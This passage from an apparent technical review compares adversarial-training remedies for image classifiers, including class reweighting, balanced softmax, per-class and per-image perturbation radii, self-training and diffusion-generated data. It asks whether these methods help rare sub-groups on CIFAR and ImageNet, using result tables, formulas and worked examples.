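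4. Convert the scores of all $k$ classes into probabilities $q$ with a softmax function, so that a higher score gives a higher probability.
5. Set $p_y=\gamma/k+(1-\gamma)q_y$ and repeat.

Dividing by $p_y$ compensates for some classes being drawn less often in training. The constant $\gamma$ guarantees every class a minimum share of the draws. With ten classes and $\gamma=0.5$, each class makes up at least 5% of the draws and at most 55%.

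The experiments compared the method with plain adversarial training and with an older method that adapts each image's probability regardless of its class. All three used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean: average | Clean: worst class | Robust: average | Robust: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.4% | 63.3% | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| Adaptive class probabilities | 83.1% | 68.3% | 50.1% | 32.0% |
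| Adaptive image probabilities | 82.8% | 62.1% | 51.1% | 23.7% |

The class method raised the worst class's clean accuracy by 5 points and its robust accuracy under PGD by 8.5, but lowered average robustness by 1.3 points. Across three repeated runs, the worst class's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the exact gain is uncertain. The worst class also improved under AutoAttack, from 12.6% to 20.7%.

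The image method hardly helped the worst class, even though it gives more weight to hard images wherever they occur. Labeling which images belong together therefore seems to matter, which is a reason to use group labels where they exist.

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* adapts the group DRO objective to classes. It minimises a weighted sum of the classes' adversarial losses, $\sum_c q_cL_c$, using the weights $q$ that make the sum largest within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\tau$ from equal weights. It limits the divergence because unrestricted group DRO tends to be too pessimistic. The method recomputes the weights for each batch, using how far the network's probability for the most likely wrong class exceeds its probability for the right one.

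On CIFAR-10, two epochs of this training raised an existing wide network's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.4% to 35.7%, while the average fell from 52.5% to 50.8%. The worst class's clean accuracy stayed at 69.7%, but it rose from 67.0% to 75.0% when the training started from a TRADES network instead. Improving a weak class's robustness therefore doesn't reliably restore its clean accuracy, the loss of which Sanyal and colleagues attribute to rare groups.

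The gains are also much smaller with many classes. On CIFAR-100, Pethick and colleagues' method raised robust accuracy on the worst class from 0% with plain adversarial training to 4%, or four of that class's 100 test images. Clean accuracy on the worst class improved more, from 6% to 25%.

### Correcting for class frequency

When some classes have few images, training can correct for their frequency directly. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, examined an earlier method called RoBal and found that one component, the balanced softmax loss, provided most of its benefit. Their simpler method, AT-BSL, is adversarial training with this loss:

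$$L=-\log\frac{n_y^{\tau}\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i^{\tau}\,e^{z_i}},$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ on the altered image, $n_i$ is the number of training images in that class, and $\tau$ is usually 1.

Suppose a common class has 5,000 images and a rare one has 100. If the network gives both the same score, the formula assigns the rare class a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. To raise this to 50%, the network must score the rare class higher by $\log 50$, or about 3.9. At test time the factors $n_i$ are gone, but the network has learned to give rare classes higher scores.

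Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, add a teacher network, which they train adversarially on a balanced set made by repeating images from rare classes and dropping some from common ones. They then train a second network of the same design on the full, unbalanced data. The second network's loss is the balanced softmax loss plus a penalty for differences between its output on an altered image and the teacher's output on the original.

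Both papers use a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest. The next table gives Cho and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint.

| Method | All: clean | All: AutoAttack | Rare classes: clean | Rare classes: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.7% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 28.8% | 70.4% | 33.1% |
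| AT-BSL | 68.4% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 22.0% |
| Balanced teacher | 70.8% | 34.3% | 73.8% | 36.9% |

Plain adversarial training performed very poorly on the rare classes. Under a weak attack of 2/255, it was even less robust on them than standard training. The frequency correction raised their clean accuracy by about 50 points, and the teacher added another 10. In their abstract, Cho and colleagues claim a 20.3-point gain in robust accuracy on rare classes. That matches the gain over RoBal at the last checkpoint, where RoBal's robustness had collapsed. At the best checkpoint, the gain is 3.8 points. RoBal's PGD figure is probably too high, though, because its overall accuracy falls by 6.5 points under AutoAttack.

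As with the atypical CIFAR-100 images, stopping plain adversarial training early lowered clean accuracy on rare classes, which was 12.7% at the best checkpoint and 20.8% at the last. With AT-BSL, stopping early raised it instead, with 63.2% at the best checkpoint and 50.1% at the last. Group DRO similarly reversed the effect of early stopping in standard training.

However, the frequency correction can't help a rare group inside a balanced class. If every class has the same number of images, the factors $n_i$ cancel, leaving the ordinary loss. The correction also misses classes that are hard for other reasons. Yue and colleagues found that cats were still the least robust class, although they had far more images than several others. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, therefore identify weak classes by their average loss during training instead of by their size.

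### A different radius for each class

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair Robust Learning, splits the robust error of a class into two parts. The clean error is the share of the class's unaltered images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it misclassifies only after an attack alters them.

Training starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures both errors for each class on validation images. If a class's clean error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance of 5 or 7 points, the method raises the weight of that class's clean loss. For boundary error it can either raise a second weight or enlarge the class's perturbation radius:

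$$\epsilon_i\leftarrow\epsilon_i\,\exp\big(\alpha\,(B_i-\tau)\big),$$

where $B_i$ is the boundary error of class $i$, $\tau$ is the tolerance and $\alpha$ is a step size. The radius can't exceed 16/255.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 5 points.

| Training | Clean: average | Clean: worst class | Robust: average | Robust: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
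| Both errors weighted | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Clean error weighted, larger radii | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| All three | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Weighting both errors raised the worst class's clean accuracy by 11.3 points and lowered the average by only half a point. This is the most encouraging result here for rare groups, because the method improves clean accuracy and can act on clean errors separately. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* later tested all three changes together on wide networks under AutoAttack. The worst class's accuracy rose from 24.4% to 33.1%, but the average fell from 52.5% to 47.0%.

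In a separate test on deer, Xu and colleagues found that giving boundary error more weight reduced it but raised the class's clean error. A larger radius reduced boundary error without raising clean error. But larger radii may not suit a rare group. In the threshold example, shrinking the rare group's radius below 0.4 restored its clean accuracy, and enlarging the radius would have worsened the conflict with the negatives. Other methods set a radius for each image instead of each class.

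### What a class average hides

All of these results are class averages, and a class average says little about a small group. Suppose 95% of a class consists of typical images, which a network classifies with 90% accuracy, and 5% belongs to a rare group with 20% accuracy. The class's accuracy is

$$0.95\times 90\%+0.05\times 20\%=86.5\%.$$

| Change | Typical images | Rare group | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
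| None | 90% | 20% | 86.5% |
| Typical images gain 2 points | 92% | 20% | 88.4% |
| Rare group gains 30 points | 90% | 50% | 88.0% |
| Typical images gain 2 points, rare group loses everything | 92% | 0% | 87.4% |

A two-point gain for the typical images raises the class average more than a 30-point gain for the rare group. In the last row, the class average is higher than before, although the network now misclassifies every image in the rare group.

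Even if accuracy on this rare group rose from 20% to 100%, the class average would rise by only 4 points. With a group of this size, most of the published 11.3-point gain from Fair Robust Learning would therefore have to come from typical images, and accuracy on the rare group might have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

Class weighting can still help a rare group indirectly by reducing the relative weight of the competing neighbouring class. In the threshold example with cross-entropy loss, giving the positive class a weight of about 3.2 moves the threshold to 1, and slightly more weight restores the rare group's clean accuracy. A rule that gives more weight to the worst class would raise the positives' weight, since they have the higher robust error.

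It works there because only one class has a rare group. If the negatives also had one, moving the threshold to help one group would harm the other. If both classes had the same error, the rule would leave their weights equal. CIFAR-10 has atypical images in every class, so class weights that help the atypical cats would probably harm the atypical dogs.

### Replacing classes with sub-groups

Most of these methods could use sub-groups in place of classes. Pethick and colleagues' method would draw a group and then one of its images, but the network would still predict the original class. Fair Robust Learning would measure the clean and boundary errors of each group. Both would need a group label for every training image. With the balanced softmax loss, the network would have to predict groups, with $n_i$ as the group sizes, and then merge those predictions into classes.

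The balanced teacher may need the fewest group labels, because only its training set has to be balanced by group. Researchers could label enough images to build that set, then train the second network on the remaining images without group labels. No one has tested whether what the teacher learned about a rare group would transfer to the second network.

Group size is a harder problem. Suppose each CIFAR-10 class had one rare group with 250 of its 5,000 images.

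- With 20 groups and $\gamma=0.5$, Pethick and colleagues' method would draw each group at least 2.5% of the time. In 50,000 draws, each rare image would come up at least five times on average, which seems manageable. A group of one image would come up at least 1,250 times.
- *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* calculates its weights from a single batch. More than half of all batches of 128 images would contain no member of a given rare group, so the method would have to carry its estimates over from earlier batches.
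- Fair Robust Learning sets aside 300 validation images per class, which is more than the whole rare group. With 50 images, an error rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points, larger than the method's tolerance.

All the experiments in these papers use whole classes as groups, and it is unclear whether anyone has since repeated them with sub-groups. Pethick and colleagues describe unlabelled sub-populations as a different setting with significant complications.

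CIFAR-100's fine labels would also make a first test of these methods fairly easy. Cutting one fine class in each coarse class from 500 training images to 100 would create 20 labelled rare groups, each making up about 5% of its coarse class. The test set would still have 100 images of each group, or 2,000 in all, which is enough to detect a change of a few points in their average clean accuracy.

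## Do more data or smaller perturbations help?

If a rare group has too few training images, the obvious remedy is to add more. In Feldman's Zipf's-law example, about 17% of the training images are each the only one from their group. With ten times as many images from the same source, that share falls to about 2.4%. If accuracy on the group falls because the attack brings its images too close to another class, a smaller perturbation radius might be enough.

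More labelled data reduces the average loss of accuracy from adversarial training. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the number of CIFAR-10 training images grew. But labelling ten times as many images is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use unlabelled images.

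### Unlabelled images with predicted labels

Several groups proposed much the same method in 2019. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call it robust self-training:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict a label for every unlabelled image.
3. Adversarially train a second network on both sets, treating the predicted labels as correct.

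The method relies on standard networks already being accurate on unaltered images. For CIFAR-10, the labelling network had a test accuracy of 96.0%. The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out relevant images and kept the 50,000 images per class that it assigned with the most confidence.

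The table combines their results for TRADES with Raghunathan and colleagues' results for the other methods. The two papers used slightly different attacks, both at a radius of 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Plain, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% |
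| TRADES, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The unlabelled images recover roughly half of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, and also improve robustness. Both figures are averages over the whole test set, so they can rise even if rare groups don't improve. In another experiment, Carmon and colleagues kept the labels of only 8,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the network still became more robust than one trained on all the labels without extra data. With so few labels kept, a group with a single labelled image would lose that label 84% of the time.

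Rare groups might still benefit indirectly from the unlabelled images. Robust accuracy declined late in training with labelled images alone, but not when the unlabelled images were added. Adding them therefore gives less reason to stop training early, and stopping early hurts clean accuracy on atypical images.

### When the predicted labels are wrong

Carmon and colleagues prove that self-training works in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, even if the first classifier is wrong on up to a third of the unlabelled examples. The second classifier averages the examples, after reversing the sign of those with a predicted label of −1. If the first classifier has an error rate of $e$, and $\mu$ is the centre of the positive class, that average is

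$$(1-2e)\,\mu+\text{noise},$$

and the noise becomes small relative to the first term as the number of examples grows. At $e=1/3$ the signal is a third of its full size but still points in the right direction.

This assumes that each class forms a single cloud of points. Suppose a rare group has its own centre, $\mu_g$, and the first classifier is wrong on 70% of it. The group's signal is then $-0.4\,\mu_g$, which points the wrong way, so more unlabelled data only reinforces the second classifier's errors on the group. If the group makes up 0.1% of the data, those mistakes add only 0.07 percentage points to the overall error rate and would be easy to miss.

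The labelled images offset some of these mistakes. Carmon and colleagues filled half of each batch with labelled images, so each labelled image came up ten times as often as an unlabelled one. If a group is equally common in both sets, and the labelling network labels a fraction $a$ of its unlabelled images correctly, then $(1+a)/2$ of the group's weight in training carries the right label, or 65% for $a=0.3$.

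For many atypical images, $a$ is probably considerably higher. Feldman and Zhang's standard networks were right on about 72% of such test images, which would give 86%. Adversarially trained networks do much worse on these images, so they could learn a lot from a standard network's labels. The groups at risk are those that standard networks also get wrong.

Choosing images by confidence probably makes things worse for those groups. An image of a cassowary never enters the training set if the classifier is unsure about it, and may enter with the label "horse" if the classifier confidently mistakes it for one. Carmon and colleagues note that many of the images chosen as frogs and deer show neither animal. They left these errors in, partly because other applications would have them too.

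In their SVHN experiment, replacing the predicted labels of 531,000 extra images with the true ones raised both clean and robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. This is weak evidence that wrong labels hardly matter, because SVHN's extra images are easier than its main training images, so most of the predicted labels were presumably right. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) reports that clean and robust accuracy both improve when the predicted labels are more accurate.

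Raghunathan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for linear regression without noise. In this setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model that supplied the labels, and its robust error equals its clean error. One of their illustrations suggests that self-training may help with rare inputs. A curve fitted to altered data follows the detail around common points but has large errors in the sparse tails, while a standard fit is a straight line that is nearly right everywhere. Self-training pulls the robust curve back towards that line.

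However, the guarantee covers only the average error. In the following example, which satisfies the theorem's assumptions, the average error falls but the rare group loses everything. There are three kinds of input, each with its own feature, and the model has one weight per feature. The only labelled example is of kind A. An attacker can replace A's feature with B's and C's features together, so a robust model's weights for B and C must add up to its weight for A.

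| Input | Share of data | Correct output | Standard model | After robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The standard model uses the smallest weights that fit the labelled example, so it is wrong on the common group B and right on the rare group C. Self-training picks the robust model whose predictions are closest to the standard model's, averaged over the unlabelled data. Some prediction has to change, and a change on C counts only a ninth as much as the same change on B because C is rarer. Self-training therefore changes the prediction on C more, and most of the standard model's error on B remains. The average squared error falls from 0.45 to 0.405, as the theorem guarantees, but the error on C rises from 0 to 0.81.

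*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) makes the same kind of argument for self-training, on the grounds that the predicted labels have low error "on expectation". This is also an average, so the error could still be high on a small group.

### Generated images

Researchers can also make new images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Adversarial training uses the generated images alongside the originals. Some generators produce an image for a requested class. Others don't take a class as input, so a classifier has to label their images, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022), and labelling errors can enter as they do in self-training.

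The average gains are large. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer, more efficient diffusion model than earlier work and no outside images. At a radius of 8/255, they reached robust accuracies of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous best results.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds the diffusion model's internal representations as a second training signal and tests up to 50 million generated images. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, adding the representations raised clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

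A clean accuracy of 93.17% is only about two points below the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues report for standard training with the same kind of network. Most of the average clean accuracy that adversarial training used to lose on CIFAR-10 has therefore been recovered. But a two-point loss could still be serious for rare groups. If it fell entirely on 5% of the test images, their accuracy would be 40 points lower.

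Generated images also shrink the gap between training and test accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) studied networks for which one can prove that no attack within the radius succeeds on a given image. Training with one, five or ten million generated images mostly closed the gap and raised the share of test images with such a proof by up to 5.28 percentage points.

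Because this gap is roughly the average memorisation score, the generated images must have made the networks depend much less on individual training images. This could help rare groups if the generator produces more cassowaries, so that the network no longer depends on the one original. But the average gap would also shrink if the original cassowary were now such a small part of the training data that the network didn't fit it at all.

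### Do generators reproduce rare groups?

A generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier. If one image shows a cassowary and the generator reproduces every group in proportion, a million generated images will include about 20 cassowaries. Twenty near-copies would add little, since the classifier already has the original and the group's share of the data stays the same. The new images help only if they vary in ways that real cassowaries do, which the generator would have to infer from other birds.

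The generator might also leave the group out, and the usual measure of image quality, FID (Fréchet inception distance), would barely change. Wang and colleagues cite a lower FID as evidence that their diffusion model is better. FID compares the mean and covariance of image features between real and generated sets. If the generated set lacks a group that makes up a share $p$ of the real images, the mean shifts in proportion to $p$, and FID squares that shift. The covariance term also grows with $p^2$ when $p$ is small. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, $p^2$ is one in a million.

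So neither average accuracy nor FID shows whether generated data covers rare groups. A more direct check would be to count how many generated images resemble each training image with a high memorisation score, and compare those counts with the counts for typical images. Someone would also need to look at the matches, because a generated image that blends a cassowary with an ostrich chick or a horse may no longer fit its label.

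General-purpose generators may have trouble with narrow categories. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) wrote captions from which a text-to-image model could produce training images. They mostly used plain class names, such as "cat", because diffusion models struggled with a larger vocabulary that included terms like "Persian cat". Text-to-image models have improved a great deal since then, so this may no longer be much of an obstacle.

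### Adding the images that a group lacks

Jain and colleagues' main method is to look for the images a network needs instead of adding data at random. They tested it on CIFAR-100 with the 20 coarse classes as labels, after making one fine class scarce in each. Among the aquatic mammals, for example, they removed 75% of the beaver images from the training set, which left about 50, compared with about 200 of each other aquatic mammal. They set aside another 40% of the original training images as a pool of extra data.

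The method then works as follows.

1. Train a ResNet18 on the reduced training set and record which validation images it gets wrong.
2. Represent each validation image with CLIP, a separate model that places images and captions in a shared space.
3. For each coarse class, fit a straight boundary in that space between the images the network got right and those it got wrong.
4. Add the 100 images from the pool that lie furthest on the wrong side, and train again.

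The boundary identified the scarce groups well. Jain and colleagues compared it with captions for the five fine classes in each coarse class, and the caption for the scarce fine class ranked first in 80% of the coarse classes and in the top two in 95%.

Choosing 100 images at random would include only about 20 beavers, while choosing perfectly could triple the number of beavers in training. The table shows the effect on overall accuracy.

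| Images added per coarse class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| 100 at random | 71.2% |
| 100 on which the network is least confident | 71.6% |
| 100 chosen with the boundary | 72.0% |

Accuracy on the scarce fine classes also rose most with the boundary method, but Jain and colleagues show this only as a graph. The scarce classes make up a fifth of the test set, so if the method's overall 0.8-point advantage over random images came entirely from them, their accuracy would be about 4 points higher than with random images. The difference would be larger if the other classes did slightly worse because they received fewer images.

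This is one of the few experiments that measure a remedy on groups known to be scarce, but it used only standard training. With adversarial training, a few dozen more beaver examples would probably help clean accuracy more than robust accuracy, since robustness needs more examples.

The setting also favoured the method, because the validation set had about 100 images of every class, including the scarce ones, which gave the method plenty of errors to learn from. For a group with one training image in 50,000, a pool would need about half a million images to supply ten more, and the validation set might not contain any.

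Jain and colleagues also tried generating the missing images. They trained a network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, found descriptions of the images it tended to misclassify, such as white cats on grass, and used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 matching images per class. Retraining the last layer with these images improved accuracy on test images close to those descriptions more than retraining with generic generated images did. Overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8% with the targeted images and to 78.4% with the generic ones. So targeted generation can help a weak group while slightly lowering overall accuracy, at least if someone can describe the group in words and the generator can produce images of it.

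### A radius for each image

Adding data leaves the attack unchanged. The alternative is to train for less robustness, most simply by shrinking the perturbation radius for every image. In Sanyal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, clean test accuracy was about 11 points higher at the smaller of their two radii. But a smaller radius also gives up robustness on typical images, including those that the network could easily classify robustly at the larger one.

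Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, therefore let the radius differ between images. Training begins with a few epochs at 8/255 for every image. After that, the method updates each image's radius once per epoch, in units of 1/255:

1. Attack the image with a radius 1.9 larger than its current one. If the network still classifies it correctly, aim for the larger radius.
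2. Otherwise, attack it with the current radius. If the network withstands this, keep the radius.
3. If that fails too, aim for a radius 1.9 smaller.
4. Move a tenth of the way from the old radius to the new target.

The radius therefore changes by at most 0.19 per epoch, and an image that fails every time takes about 42 epochs to go from 8 to 0. The network trains on the altered image unless it misclassifies the original, in which case it trains on the original. This exception may matter as much for rare images as the changing radius, because the network must classify an image correctly before it trains on the altered version.

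The next table shows clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack. The test radius is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 16/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Clean: standard | Clean: fixed radius | Clean: adaptive | Robust: fixed radius | Robust: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.2% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.9% | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
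| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 51.0% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 22.7% |

Adaptive radii recover between 37% and 47% of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. They reduce robustness slightly on CIFAR-10 and substantially on ImageNet, though the effect also depends on the strength of the attack. At an attack radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, the network trained with adaptive radii is about 11 points more robust than the one trained with a fixed radius, because it classifies many more images correctly to begin with. At 12/255, it is about 5 points less robust. On both CIFAR datasets, adaptive radii also beat reducing the radius uniformly to any value between 1/255 and 8/255.

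Balaji and colleagues' robustness figures may be too high. They used many attack steps, but GAIRAT also looked robust under PGD and did much worse under other attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA, another method with a radius for each image, was no more robust than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

### What a smaller radius does for a rare image

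Balaji and colleagues argue that some images lie so close to another class that no classifier could protect them at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Yang and colleagues' distance measurements make this unlikely for most CIFAR-10 images. However, a network's decision boundary may run close to an image even if its pixels are far from those of every other class. A smaller radius would then make that image easier to fit.

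The published accuracies are all averages, so they don't show whether rare images get smaller radii or benefit from them. Most of the small-radius examples that Balaji and colleagues show look ambiguous, such as a bird that could pass for a deer. A clear photograph of a cassowary isn't ambiguous in that sense, and its radius would shrink only while the network kept failing on it.

That might not last. Xu and colleagues' networks eventually withstood attacks on most atypical training images but on few of the matching test images. The update rule uses only the training image, so it would start to raise the cassowary's radius once the network had memorised that image, no matter how badly the network did on other cassowaries.

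A large radius for typical images can also leave too little room for a rare image nearby. If two images from different classes are a distance $D$ apart, no classifier can protect both once their radii add up to more than $D$. The adaptive rule keeps raising the radius of any image that withstands the attack, and the average radius on CIFAR-10 settled at around 11/255. In the threshold example, where the rare group is at a distance of 1 from the negatives, a radius of 0.9 for the negatives would leave only 0.1 for the rare group. Capping every radius at the perturbation size the network has to withstand in use would avoid this.

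Dong and colleagues suggest keeping the radius but changing the label. They argue that when an image lies near the boundary, its altered versions shouldn't carry a fully confident label, and they add a penalty that discourages overconfident predictions. This largely removed the late decline in robust accuracy, so it could also let a network train long enough to fit atypical images.

A smaller radius lets the network classify an unaltered cassowary correctly by no longer requiring it to withstand the full attack, so the rare group is still not safe. On average this may be a good tradeoff, because atypical images gain so little robustness from adversarial training anyway. It is worse if the attacker can choose which image to alter, since rare images would then be the easiest targets.
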